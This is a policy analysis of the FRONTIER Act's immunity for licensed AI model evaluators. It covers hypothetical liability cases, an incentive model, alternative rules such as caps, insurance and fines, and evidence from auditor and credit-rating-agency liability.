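The FRONTIER Act would also make it easier to sue than the PREP Act does. A PREP Act plaintiff can sue only in the federal district court in Washington and must swear to the complaint and attach a doctor's statement. The FRONTIER Act has none of these requirements, nor the PREP Act's three-judge panel. It also omits a rule that usually protects manufacturers and distributors unless the government has already taken successful enforcement action against them. But victims of an AI catastrophe would face the same definition of willful misconduct as PREP Act plaintiffs.

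### No compensation fund

Unlike the PREP Act, the FRONTIER Act has no compensation fund. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42 § 247d–6e*, the PREP Act's fund pays medical benefits and lost income for deaths and serious injuries that a covered product directly caused. The injured person doesn't need to prove that anyone did wrong. They must normally apply to the fund before suing, but can go to court if the government takes more than 240 days to decide. If it offers compensation, they have to choose between accepting it and suing.

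Maglio considers the fund inadequate. People have only a year from the injury to apply, the fund pays nothing for pain and suffering, and no court can review the government's decision. Even so, a family that cannot prove willful misconduct has some chance of payment.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors could defend leaving out a compensation fund on the grounds that the bill grants narrower immunity than the PREP Act. The PREP Act protects the manufacturer, so an injured patient may have nobody else to sue. The FRONTIER Act protects only the assessor and leaves the developer open to ordinary lawsuits. A developer big enough to need an IVO might well be able to pay for a disaster just above the bill's threshold, but it might not be able to pay for one that killed 50,000 people.

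### Three invented attacks

In each of these cases, a licensed IVO has assessed a model and reported that its safeguards are acceptable. Criminals then get the model to help them write malware that isn't publicly available, and use that malware to disable the safety systems at a chemical plant.

In its assessment, the IVO carelessly skips a test that any competent evaluator would have run. The explosion kills 60 people and destroys $2 billion of property.

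Either figure alone meets the bill's threshold, so the IVO is immune from negligence claims. The families can't use the exception because carelessness isn't willful misconduct. The immunity also blocks claims by the owners of the damaged property and by any insurer that paid them and tried to recover the money from the IVO.

All of them can still sue the developer under ordinary state law. They would have to prove, for example, that the developer was careless in releasing the model and that this caused the explosion. The developer could blame the criminals or the plant's operator, and might use the IVO's favourable report as evidence that it had been careful.

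**A false report and 60 deaths.** This time the IVO runs the test and finds that the model will help with the malware. The IVO is afraid of losing the developer as a client, so it reports that the model refused.

The families and the seriously injured can now sue the IVO in federal court. The false report breaks the IVO's obligations under section 5, so the IVO loses the defence that it followed the rules. But it could argue that its purpose was to keep a client, not to hurt anyone. The plaintiffs' best answer is that deceiving the government was itself a wrongful purpose. They would also have to show that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit, and that an honest report would have prevented the explosion.

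Although the IVO lied, the property owners still can't recover anything from it, because the exception doesn't cover property damage. If the explosion had destroyed $2 billion of property without seriously injuring anyone, nobody could have sued the IVO for that loss.

**A careless assessment and 12 deaths.** The IVO makes the same mistake as in the first case, but the explosion kills 12 people, seriously injures 10 and destroys $300 million of property.

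The harm is below both thresholds, so the victims would argue that no catastrophic risk materialised and that the IVO therefore has no immunity. If they are right, the families, the injured and the property owners can sue the IVO for ordinary negligence. They wouldn't need to prove willful misconduct, but they would still have to show that the IVO owed them a duty of care.

The IVO would argue that the model created a foreseeable risk of a mass-casualty attack, that such an attack happened, and that it was luck that fewer people died. The bill gives this argument a little support, because its list of critical safety incidents includes "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which suggests that the risk materialises first and the harm follows.

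The victims' reading seems more natural, because the threshold is part of the definition of catastrophic risk. But it would, strangely, make a careless IVO liable if its mistake contributed to 12 deaths and immune if it contributed to 60. The outcome of a lawsuit could even change while people were in hospital, because the bill counts deaths and serious injuries together. Twelve deaths and 38 serious injuries would fall just short of the threshold, and one more serious injury would bring the total to 51 and give the IVO immunity.

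| | Careless, 60 deaths | False report, 60 deaths | Careless, 12 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families and seriously injured people against the IVO | No claim | Yes, if they prove willful misconduct | Probably yes, for negligence |
| Property owners against the IVO | No claim | No claim | Probably yes, for negligence |
| Anyone harmed against the developer | Yes, under state law | Yes, under state law | Yes, under state law |

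A "yes" in the table means only that the immunity clause doesn't block the claim.

### What the clause leaves alone

The developer gets no protection from the clause, whereas Ohio's bill would make developers of verified models much harder to sue.

An immune IVO could still lose its licence, since revocation isn't a claim for loss. For the same reason, the clause shouldn't block a criminal prosecution over a false report.

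The clause also doesn't protect an IVO from lawsuits when there has been no catastrophe. This means an IVO is protected from the victims of a report that was too lenient, but not from a client who objects that a report was too harsh. For example, if an IVO wrongly reports that a model is dangerous and the developer loses a $200 million contract, the developer could try to sue for breach of contract or negligence. Section 5(q) wouldn't help the IVO because no catastrophic risk materialised, though the IVO might have other defences or a contract term that limits what it has to pay.

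### Staff, subcontractors and compliance auditors

The clause protects "an IVO" and doesn't mention the people who work for one. The PREP Act expressly covers the officials, agents and employees of the organisations it protects. After the first invented attack, the families might therefore try to sue the lead assessor who signed the report. A court might extend the immunity to her, because otherwise plaintiffs could easily get round it by suing staff. But the drafters had the PREP Act's longer list to work from and didn't copy it, which weakens her claim to immunity. If the IVO had promised to cover its employees' legal costs, it would have to pay despite its own immunity.

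It is similarly unclear whether the immunity covers subcontractors. A licensed accounting firm might hire a small nonprofit to run its biology tests. Under the bill, the nonprofit would "stand in the place of" the IVO, and could argue that it shares the IVO's immunity. The families would reply that this phrase comes from a paragraph about passing on obligations, and that the immunity requires a licence. The PREP Act expressly treats a manufacturer's subcontractors as manufacturers, but section 5(q) has no such wording. A cautious nonprofit might refuse the work, or demand that the accounting firm promise to cover any damages.

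Unlicensed compliance auditors clearly have no immunity. If both the auditor and the IVO carelessly overlooked the same missing safeguard, the victims could sue only the auditor and the developer. The auditor would have a good defence if the developer's framework didn't require the safeguard, and a weaker one if it did.

The immunity's scope is less clear if one licensed firm both assesses a model and audits compliance. The firm could claim that its immunity also covers a careless audit, since the clause protects it from all claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed.

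### Contract claims after a catastrophe

Suppose the developer pays the families $400 million after the first attack and then sues the IVO for part of the money because the IVO's contract required the test it skipped. The developer's loss arose from the catastrophe, so the clause appears to bar the claim. The words "all claims" make it difficult for the developer to argue that Congress meant to protect IVOs from lawsuits by injured strangers but not from lawsuits over their own contracts.

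The developer would have a stronger claim for the return of the IVO's $5 million fee, because it would have lost that money as soon as it paid for a test that the IVO never ran, whether or not anyone attacked the plant. But the clause also covers losses "relating to" a catastrophe, and the IVO would argue that the developer complained only because of the explosion.

The bill doesn't specify whether an IVO can waive its immunity by contract. If it can, a developer could require a waiver before hiring the IVO. Victims wouldn't benefit from the waiver unless the contract also gave them a right to sue.

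### How the June draft differed

Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, wrote that the June draft provided "a liability shield for these IVOs". The July clause has nearly the same wording, but changes elsewhere in the bill affect what it covers.

In the June draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, the immunity also covered compliance audits, because IVOs carried them out. It would probably have applied to more models too, because more developers needed an IVO.

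The July bill also changed the definition of catastrophic risk by adding a requirement that the harm come from a single incident. If criminals used one model in five separate attacks that each killed 12 people, an IVO would have had a good argument for immunity under the June draft, because the deaths totaled 60. Under the July bill, each attack would probably fall below the threshold.

The July definition is broader in one respect, because it adds help with cyber weapons. Under the June draft, a cyberattack counted only if the model carried it out with no meaningful human oversight. The hypothetical attacks on the chemical plant might not have qualified, because criminals used the malware themselves. In that case, the families of the 60 victims could have sued the IVO for negligence.

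The June draft also required plaintiffs to set out each part of their claim in detail. It copied this rule from the PREP Act without fully adapting it, so a plaintiff would have had to describe misconduct relating to a "covered countermeasure", the PREP Act's term for a vaccine or similar product. The July bill drops the whole rule. Federal courts already require plaintiffs to describe fraud in detail, so the change may not help plaintiffs much in a case about a false report.

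The June draft didn't specify whether an IVO would keep its immunity for an earlier assessment if a catastrophe happened after the draft's three-year term ended. The July bill has no end date, so this question doesn't arise.

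## The cases for and against immunity for licensed evaluators

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors gave no reason for the immunity clause when they introduced the bill. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight* (2026), the press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes all six sponsors, and none mentions the clause. In its summary of the June draft, Rep. Lori Trahan's office covers the immunity in one sentence and also gives no reason for it.

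The bill's outside supporters and critics have concentrated on parts other than evaluator immunity. Fathom welcomed a market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes", but did not mention that most victims of those outcomes could not sue the verifiers. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill would displace state laws at once, although the market for evaluators will take years to build. Neither that paper nor the detailed critique *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* raises evaluator immunity. Most of the arguments for and against immunity therefore come from disputes over similar rules, or follow from how the bill would work.

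### The case for immunity

An evaluator's fee is tiny compared with the damages that victims of a catastrophe could claim. The bill's threshold for property damage is $1 billion, so one successful claim could probably bankrupt any specialist evaluator working today. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Gillian Hadfield says a few small organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, do the best independent work. She supports licensing because it would turn them into a real industry. Investors and engineers may be slow to join that industry if one mistake can bankrupt a firm.

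Evaluators might not be able to buy enough insurance. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked governments for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes insurers' retreat mainly to a lack of information. Insurers can't see which models their clients use or whether those clients' claimed safety controls exist, so they can't set a sensible price.

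Both accounts concern companies that use AI. Insuring an evaluator would probably be no easier, because the insurer would have to judge the evaluator's competence as well as the danger of its client's model. Insurers also want trusted assessments before they cover AI risks, but evaluators may want insurance before they provide those assessments.

Even a careful evaluator could be sued. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) gives the example of an auditor who takes due care and approves the AI system in a self-driving car that later causes an accident. A court might clear the auditor, but only after an expensive lawsuit. The paper suggests considering either an exemption from liability or an insurance system.

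Fear of lawsuits could also make reports less useful. An evaluator might fill a report with qualifications and avoid a clear conclusion. Its staff might stop writing down half-formed suspicions, because a plaintiff's lawyer could later use them as proof that the evaluator knew about the danger. The FRONTIER Act relies on an IVO to withdraw a favourable finding within seven days of deciding that it no longer holds. Without immunity, the withdrawal would give future plaintiffs evidence that the first report was wrong, so the IVO would have a reason to delay that decision, even though a quick one would benefit the public most.

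Supporters can also argue that the developer should bear the loss because it builds the model, decides when to release it and earns the revenue. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, notes that frontier developers "already have considerable liability exposure" under ordinary negligence law if they develop, store or release their systems carelessly. Making the developer responsible for the whole loss gives the company that can fix the flaw the strongest incentive to do so. If the evaluator shared the loss, the developer might bear less of it.

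The last argument for immunity is that evaluators would still answer to the government. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that evaluators would have to protect their reputations, and that the Commerce Department could revoke their licences for "biased or shoddy work". He says developers would avoid an evaluator known to be slow, incompetent or expensive. But developers might also avoid one known for finding too many problems, so the threat of losing a licence would have to be the main check on evaluators.

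### The case against immunity

Immunity removes a defendant from whom victims could recover money. The loss might be small if the developer is rich and clearly at fault, because the evaluator could have added little to what the developer pays. It matters much more if only the evaluator was careless. Suppose a developer hires a respected licensed evaluator, gives it full access and makes every change it recommends, but the evaluator carelessly skips a test and a catastrophe follows. The developer could argue that it acted reasonably by relying on a licensed expert. If the jury agrees, the victims can't recover from the developer for negligence, and they can't sue the evaluator at all.

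Immunity could reduce what victims recover even if the developer was partly to blame. Some states let a jury assign a share of the fault to someone who isn't in the lawsuit, which reduces the defendant's payment by that share. If a jury assigned an immune IVO 20% of the fault for a $400 million loss, the victims might never recover that $80 million. States differ on whether juries may assign fault to an immune party, and the bill doesn't settle the question.

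A careless evaluator would also pay nothing to the government, because the bill's civil penalties for violations of section 5 fall only on developers. It could lose its licence, but an Under Secretary who had approved its methods might be reluctant to admit they were bad. Injured people don't need an official's permission to sue, so lawsuits provide a check on the evaluator even if the regulator has failed.

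The complete defence for IVOs that follow official guidance adds to this problem by giving them a reason to lobby for undemanding guidance, and to keep using a recommended test even once newer models can defeat it. Its practical effect is limited, however, because the immunity already blocks claims for carelessness. The defence only affects plaintiffs who might otherwise have proved intentional wrongdoing.

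Lawsuits also reveal information. In discovery, the families' lawyers could read the evaluator's test logs and question the staff who ran the tests. The public might then learn that the evaluator had skipped the same test for its other clients. Immunity would prevent this in most cases, and the bill also exempts IVO reports from freedom of information requests.

Two features of the system would reduce this loss. Families suing the developer could still ask the court to order the IVO to hand over relevant documents, as lawyers often do with organisations that aren't being sued. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives also lets the Under Secretary demand an IVO's supporting materials and order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" its findings. An Under Secretary who used these powers could catch poor work before anyone was hurt, which a lawsuit over a catastrophe can't do.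 But nothing requires the Under Secretary to repeat an assessment or publish the results.

Lawyers and academics have made related objections to other immunities. The Consumer Attorneys of California opposed legal protection for certified developers, and the trial lawyer Maglio opposes the pandemic law from which the FRONTIER Act takes its wording. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, call limits on ordinary liability "a risky bet" while nobody knows how large AI risks are or how to control them reliably. They were responding to a California report on frontier AI policy, not to a proposal for evaluators, but their argument partly applies here because an immunity written now would cover models whose dangers Congress can't yet describe. It is weaker against evaluator immunity than against developer immunity because developers would remain liable.

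A more basic objection concerns whom the evaluator serves. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards*, part of the Commerce Department office's work on AI accountability, raises the question of whether auditors who do faulty work should answer only to their clients or also to everyone else, as "public fiduciaries". A fiduciary has a legal duty to put someone else's interests first. If Congress requires these assessments mainly to protect the public, it seems odd for the developer to have more power than the public to sue over a bad report.

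### A simple model of the incentives

A short formula shows how much the threat of a lawsuit might change an evaluator's behaviour. Let *p* be the chance that, during a year's work for one client, an evaluator carelessly misses a flaw and a catastrophe follows. Let *D* be the damage, and let *A* be the total of the evaluator's assets and insurance. If victims always sue and win, then:

expected liability = *p* × the smaller of *D* and *A*

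The formula uses the smaller figure because an evaluator can't pay more than it has. Economists call those who can't pay for all the harm they cause "judgment-proof". According to Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025), this is one of the main reasons AI developers underinvest in safety. Evaluators are usually much poorer than developers, so the problem is worse for them.

All the numbers in this example are invented. The evaluator has assets of $20 million and no insurance, and a catastrophe would cause $2 billion of damage. The client pays $5 million a year. An ordinary assessment costs $4.7 million, which leaves the evaluator $300,000 before any liability. With that assessment, *p* is 2%. An extra test would cost $500,000 and cut *p* to 1%.

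The extra test is well worth $500,000 to the public, because it reduces the expected damage from $40 million to $20 million. But the evaluator can't lose more than its $20 million, so liability makes it bear only 1% of the harm. The test would reduce its expected liability from $400,000 to $200,000, which is less than the test costs, so it skips the test.

Liability also makes the work unprofitable, because the evaluator's expected liability of $400,000 a year exceeds its $300,000 margin by $100,000. The threat of lawsuits therefore leads it to turn down the client rather than run the extra test.

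With immunity, the evaluator earns $300,000 and takes the job, but still skips the test. This could easily be better than having no evaluator. If the chance of a catastrophe without an assessment were 5%, the expected damage would be $100 million, and even the ordinary assessment would reduce it by $60 million.

But the evaluator could cover its loss by charging an extra $100,000, which a developer with over $5 billion in revenue could easily afford. The developer would also be legally required to use an IVO. The example therefore supports immunity only if something other than the average cost deters evaluators.

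The risk of ruin might justify immunity. If an evaluator had two clients for ten years, and each year's work for each client carried a separate 2% risk of a claim that would take everything it had, it would have about a one in three chance of facing such a claim. A nonprofit that also does valuable research might refuse that risk at any realistic fee. Legal costs might also justify immunity, because a careful evaluator could spend $3 million defending a case and win. The prospect of that bill discourages good evaluators as well as bad ones, and gives neither much reason to do better work.

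The formula also implies that evaluators with more assets have more reason to leave. At a *p* of 2%, an evaluator with $2 million in assets has an expected liability of $40,000, while an accounting firm with $1 billion has one of $20 million. The firm might refuse the work or create a small subsidiary to do it. Without a minimum requirement for assets or insurance, liability therefore tends to leave the work to the organisations with the fewest assets.

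Revocation could be an even weaker threat if officials revoked licenses only after a catastrophe. Losing its license would cost the immune evaluator perhaps ten years of profits, or $3 million. If the extra test cut the chance of that loss by one percentage point, it would be worth only $30,000 to the evaluator, far less than the test costs. The threat would be much stronger if officials regularly found careless work before anyone was hurt.

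Real incentives are probably weaker than the formula suggests, because victims would not always win. They would first have to establish that the evaluator owed them a duty of care. This weakens both the case for relying on lawsuits to make evaluators careful and the claim that evaluators need complete immunity to stay in business.

### Middle options

Congress could also choose a rule between ordinary liability and almost complete immunity. The table shows how several rules would affect the invented evaluator if its fee stayed at $5 million and its insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out, with a lower premium for careful work.

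| Rule | Yearly profit without the extra test | Yearly profit with the extra test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability, $20 million in assets | −$100,000 | −$400,000 |
| Complete immunity | $300,000 | −$200,000 |
| Damages cap of $10 million | $100,000 | −$300,000 |
| Ordinary liability, with insurance that raises the total to $100 million | −$1.7 million | −$1.2 million |
| Immunity from lawsuits, with a $3 million fine for skipping the test and a 25% chance of getting caught | −$450,000 | −$200,000 |

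Only the insurance and the fine make the extra test the better choice, and both require raising the original fee, to at least $6.2 million with the insurance or $5.2 million with the fine.

#### A damages cap

A liability cap limits what an evaluator must pay after one catastrophe. It would reduce the risk of bankruptcy while still giving victims some money. It would also make insurance easier to buy, because the insurer would know its maximum loss.

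A cap on liability helps an evaluator only if it is lower than the evaluator's resources. A cap of $100 million would not protect an organisation that has only $20 million. But a cap low enough to protect a small nonprofit would weaken its incentive to be careful, and damages up to that cap would hardly affect a large accounting firm. Congress could instead set the cap as a multiple of the evaluator's fee, so that bigger contracts carried greater potential liability.

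#### Compulsory insurance

An insurance requirement would guarantee victims a minimum amount and prevent an evaluator from avoiding responsibility by having no money. The insurer could also act as a second supervisor. LawAI, a think tank where Weil and Arnold have worked, explains that insurers profit when their customers have fewer accidents. Car insurers therefore offer safety training and use devices that monitor driving. Similarly, an insurer might check a sample of an evaluator's tests.

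In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, LawAI proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. The insurer would risk its own capital on its assessment of the developer, whereas an immune IVO risks only its licence and future fees. Insuring developers might work better than insuring evaluators, because developers can afford much more cover.

Insurance can't be combined with complete immunity, however, because an evaluator that nobody can sue has no liability to insure. Congress would have to allow negligence claims at least up to the insured amount.

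Congress would also need to find willing insurers. CSIS estimates that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature. If a licence required cover that nobody sold, the Under Secretary couldn't license any IVOs, and developers' duty to hire one would never begin. A small insurance requirement that rose as the market grew would be safer.

A mutual insurer, which its customers own, might start sooner than a commercial one. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) proposes one for frontier AI companies. The insurer would enforce standards and review incidents, with the companies' own money at stake. The proposal would need changes before it could cover evaluators, because an evaluator shouldn't depend for its insurance on the companies it assesses.

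#### Immunity for negligence but not recklessness

Congress could keep the protection for ordinary mistakes but let victims sue an evaluator that knowingly took an unreasonable risk. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2081* (2025), a bill to give certain AI developers immunity, would not protect developers who act recklessly.

One of the worst faults in the FRONTIER Act's exception to immunity is that it doesn't cover recklessness. Extending the exception to recklessness would fix this, but an evaluator that was merely careless, such as one that forgot to run a test, would still be immune. Plaintiffs might also call every mistake reckless, so evaluators would still face some legal costs, although judges could dismiss the weakest claims early.

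#### A compensation fund

A fund would pay victims without making them prove fault. Its main advantage is that compensation wouldn't depend on the evaluator's finances. In the hypothetical example, the evaluator could cover only 1% of the damage even if paying ruined it, so victims need another source of money whether or not they can sue.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates roughly five companies would be large enough to need an IVO. If each paid $100 million a year, the fund would take four years to reach $2 billion. Congress could instead let the fund collect payments after a disaster. The Oxford post proposes making frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them can't afford, much as the insurance industry covers customers of an insurer that fails. This would give each company a reason to watch its rivals' safety practices, but a careful company might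 object to paying for a reckless one.

Even the whole industry might not have enough money to cover the largest disasters. Trout (2024) notes that governments have historically acted as the insurer of last resort for risks that private companies can't cover, for example by reinsuring terrorism risk. A fund wouldn't make evaluators more careful unless their payments depended on the quality of their work.

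#### Penalties payable to the government

Fines could punish careless work before it caused a catastrophe. In the invented example, the fine works because a careless evaluator has a 25% chance of getting caught each year, compared with a 2% chance of a disaster. The fine also costs developers less than the insurance because the evaluator never has to cover a share of a $2 billion loss.

The FRONTIER Act already contains much of what this option needs. The Under Secretary can order another IVO to repeat an assessment. If Congress extended the bill's civil penalties to IVOs, the Under Secretary could also recommend a fine when the first IVO had skipped a test that any competent evaluator would have run. But fines give victims nothing, and their effect depends entirely on the government's willingness and ability to check. If the chance of getting caught fell from 25% to 5%, the fine would have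 to exceed $10 million to have the same effect.

#### Protection only for evaluators that publish

Congress could grant an IVO immunity only if it published its methods, the limits on its access and any later change to its findings. These disclosures would replace some of the information that lawsuits might have uncovered, and other researchers could point out a weak test while there was still time to fix it.

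*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes a similar exchange in aviation, where people who promptly report a near miss are almost always immune from discipline. It uses this example to argue for better incident reporting by AI companies, but the same reasoning supports conditional protection for evaluators. Aviation offers immunity in return for information that would otherwise stay hidden. The FRONTIER Act calls for IVOs to report to the government, but their immunity doesn't depend on telling the public anything.

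The bill would need one further change, because it leaves both redaction and publication to the developer. An IVO shouldn't lose its immunity because its client redacted too much. Congress could give IVOs their own right to publish, with a quick government review to remove details that would help someone build a weapon.

#### Immunity that ends with the licence

A reply to a reader on Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball's AI policy newsletter, suggests making certified developers liable after the fact for harms serious enough to make them lose their certification. Congress could adapt this for evaluators by removing an IVO's immunity for any assessment that led the Under Secretary to revoke its licence.

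This would let victims sue over the worst work without exposing every evaluator to every claim. But it would need a narrower test for revocation, since even a careful IVO can lose its licence under the FRONTIER Act. The Under Secretary might also hesitate even longer to revoke a licence, knowing that this could expose the IVO to billions of dollars in claims.

Combining fines with a compensation fund looks more promising. The fines would give evaluators a reason to do careful work each year, and the fund would pay victims far more than an evaluator could. Evaluators could then keep their immunity from negligence claims, but Congress would still have good reason to let victims sue over recklessness.

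## What liability has done to other auditors and certifiers

Nobody can yet compare AI evaluators that victims can sue with those they can't. Financial auditors, credit rating agencies and product certifiers are the nearest substitutes, because lawmakers and courts have changed how easily people can sue them. The research on auditors is the strongest, partly because companies go bankrupt often enough for researchers to count the warnings auditors gave or missed.

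### Auditors and people outside the contract

The leading American case on auditors' liability concerned a rubber importer in the 1920s. The accounting firm Touche, Niven certified the importer's accounts, which included money from invented sales. A lender called Ultramares relied on the accounts, lost its money and sued the auditors for negligence. In 1931 New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a careless slip could otherwise expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class."

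Supporters of immunity for IVOs make much the same argument today, but Cardozo's rule protected auditors less than the FRONTIER Act would protect IVOs. Ultramares could still sue for fraud, and an auditor who claimed to know something without any real basis could be guilty of fraud. That sort of recklessness would not meet the bill's definition of willful misconduct.

Some states now follow rules close to New York's, while others also let the foreseen users of an audit sue the auditor for negligence. LawNet traces this expansion to a Rhode Island federal court in 1968. These cases are mostly about lost money. Courts are often more willing to find a duty of care when carelessness causes physical injury, so after a catastrophe an IVO without immunity might be more exposed to liability than an auditor.

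### Fewer warnings after the 1995 reform

If an auditor seriously doubts that a client can stay in business, it adds a "going-concern" warning to its report. According to *There's No Place Like Home*, people generally consider this the first public signal that a company is about to fail. Clients dislike the warnings, which can frighten off lenders. An auditor that wants to keep a client therefore has a reason to leave the warning out, but the fear of a lawsuit discourages it from doing so.

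Congress reduced that fear with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. *The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation* (Geiger, 2001) explains that the act made it difficult to bring a successful class action against an auditor. An auditor that had failed to warn about a company's collapse would also pay only its own share of the damages.

Marshall Geiger and K. Raghunandan examined the last audit reports of 383 public companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1991 and 1998. They adjusted for each company's size, financial stress and record of default, and for the timing of the audit and the bankruptcy. Auditors were less likely to have given a warning after the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. They gave fewer warnings to failing companies with milder signs of distress, where they had more room for judgement.

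A larger study, *Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments* (Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama, 2006), reached the same result. Among 694 companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 2001, warnings became significantly less likely after the act, and the drop was sharpest at the Big 6, then the largest accounting firms. This fits the expected-liability model, in which the threat of damages has more effect on an evaluator that can afford to pay them.

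Since every company in these two samples failed, fewer warnings meant more missed failures. But the samples can't show whether auditors also gave fewer false warnings to companies that survived. *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2002) covers a broader group of 1,871 financially stressed companies. Warnings were less likely in 1996–97 than in 1992–93, and less likely again in 1999–2000.

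The liability explanation does not easily account for that second drop, because the act was already in force in 1996. Auditors may have adjusted slowly, or something else may have made them more lenient. The act also applied to all public companies at once, so these studies have no unaffected group for comparison. In favor of the liability explanation, the act wrote auditors' duty to report going-concern doubts into law, which should have produced more warnings, if anything.

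### Comparing one state with another

In *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting*, Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans (2016) compared states and found that auditors were more likely to warn about distressed clients in states where outsiders could sue auditors more easily and where an auditor might have to pay other defendants' shares of the damages.

They then used two sudden legal changes, in California in 1992 and New Jersey in 1995, that drastically restricted outsiders' claims against auditors. They compared how warnings to companies changed in those states with how they changed elsewhere. A national boom should have affected both groups, so it can't easily explain a difference between them. Warnings fell significantly in California and New Jersey relative to the other states. This is the best evidence that liability makes auditors more willing to report bad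 news, although it rests on only two legal changes.

Liability also seems to affect how cautiously auditors treat a client's estimates. *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting* (2012) uses 3,107 observations from 1993 to 2004 of the money that insurers set aside for future claims. Each insurer was private and operated in only one state, which mostly removed the influence of federal securities law. The study presents evidence that auditors demanded more conservative reporting in states where outsiders could more easily sue them for negligence.

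More caution doesn't necessarily produce more accurate accounts. *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality* (Temple University's Fox School, 2025) describes how Hyun Jong Park and colleagues tested accuracy by counting restatements, which are corrections a company has to make to accounts it has already published. They used data from 2000 to 2015 on a rule that limits when auditors can blame a client's negligence in lawsuits by third parties. States that adopt the rule put more of the liability on auditors, and less on their clients, than states that reject it.

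Restatements fell when clients bore more liability, but did not change significantly when auditors bore more. The clients also paid higher audit fees, which suggests they were buying more thorough audits. The effects were strongest for large companies and for those most exposed to lawsuits. By contrast, *What happens when auditors are sued?* from Temple University's Fox School reports that Barbara Su and her co-authors found better audits, and better access to loans for clients, where auditors faced a higher risk of lawsuits.

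Park's result is encouraging for the FRONTIER Act, because the bill leaves developers open to ordinary lawsuits. A developer that fears a lawsuit may pay for a more careful assessment even if nobody can sue the assessor.

The findings on warnings are less encouraging. An IVO deciding whether to call a developer's safeguards inadequate is in much the same position as an auditor deciding whether to warn about bankruptcy, because both must make a judgement that the client may resent. But this similarity doesn't show that the effect would be the same size for IVOs.

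Auditors have thousands of clients and decades-old standards that a court can apply. An IVO might have only two clients, so losing one would hurt it more, and no settled standard, so its carelessness would be harder to prove. Bankruptcies also tend to expose a lenient auditor within a year or two, while the catastrophe that would expose a lenient IVO might never happen.

### Whether lawsuits drove auditors out

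In 1990, lawsuits bankrupted Laventhol & Horwath, then the seventh largest audit firm in the United States, according to *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability* (Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan, 2020). The paper also cites an industry body's 2008 estimate that lawsuits cost audit firms roughly 15% of their revenue.

Yet public companies could still find auditors. The law required them to buy audits, so audit firms could pass on much of the cost of liability in higher fees. IVOs would have the same advantage, but they couldn't spread the risk over thousands of clients. The seventh-largest audit firm couldn't survive its lawsuits, so a nonprofit with 20 researchers has good reason to worry about even one.

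Honigsberg and her colleagues also examined which legal changes protect auditors most. They collected federal shareholder class actions from 1996 to mid-2016, including 504 that named auditors as defendants. On average, shareholders filed 223 suits a year and named 26 auditors. From 2012 on, only 3% to 6% of suits each year named an auditor. The decline remained after the researchers accounted for serious restatements, so better auditing alone doesn't explain it.

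One study compared two Supreme Court decisions. *Tellabs*, in 2007, changed how strong a plaintiff's allegations of intent had to be at the start of a case, and the study found only limited evidence that this had an effect. *Janus*, in 2011, allowed shareholders to sue only the party with "ultimate authority" over a false statement, not an auditor that had helped a client prepare one. *Janus* clearly reduced auditors' exposure to liability in the regions where courts had previously allowed such claims.

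This suggests that the FRONTIER Act's definition of willful misconduct matters more than the procedural hurdles its sponsors left out when they adapted the PREP Act. Victims may gain little from easier procedures if they still have to prove that an IVO intended to achieve a wrongful purpose.

### The rating agencies' refusal in 2010

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Before 2010, the agencies were close to immune from liability. Courts often treated ratings as opinions protected by free speech, so investors had to prove that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. A rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, also shielded agencies from liability as experts when a bond's offering documents quoted their ratings.

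The agencies' ratings in those years were often badly wrong. Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022) puts the default rate at around 30% to 35% for mortgage-backed securities that the agencies originally gave their top grade over a ten-year period. This doesn't prove that weak liability caused the bad ratings, because the companies selling the securities also paid the agencies.

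The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the financial crisis, ended the SEC's exemption of credit rating agencies from liability as experts on 22 July 2010. A bond issuer could then include a rating in its offering documents only if the agency consented to be named as an expert, as auditors do. If the agency consented, investors could sue it over a materially false rating without proving that it had lied.

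The credit rating agencies refused to let their ratings appear in public offering documents. Sellers of ordinary corporate bonds could leave the ratings out, but SEC rules required many sellers of asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from a pool of loans, to disclose them. Treasury & Risk's *Raters Strike Before Ink Is Dry* (2010) reports that the refusal froze new sales in that market. Ford's lending arm had to postpone a $1.08 billion sale of bonds backed by car loans after Standard & Poor's, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS withdrew their ratings from public offering documents, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*.

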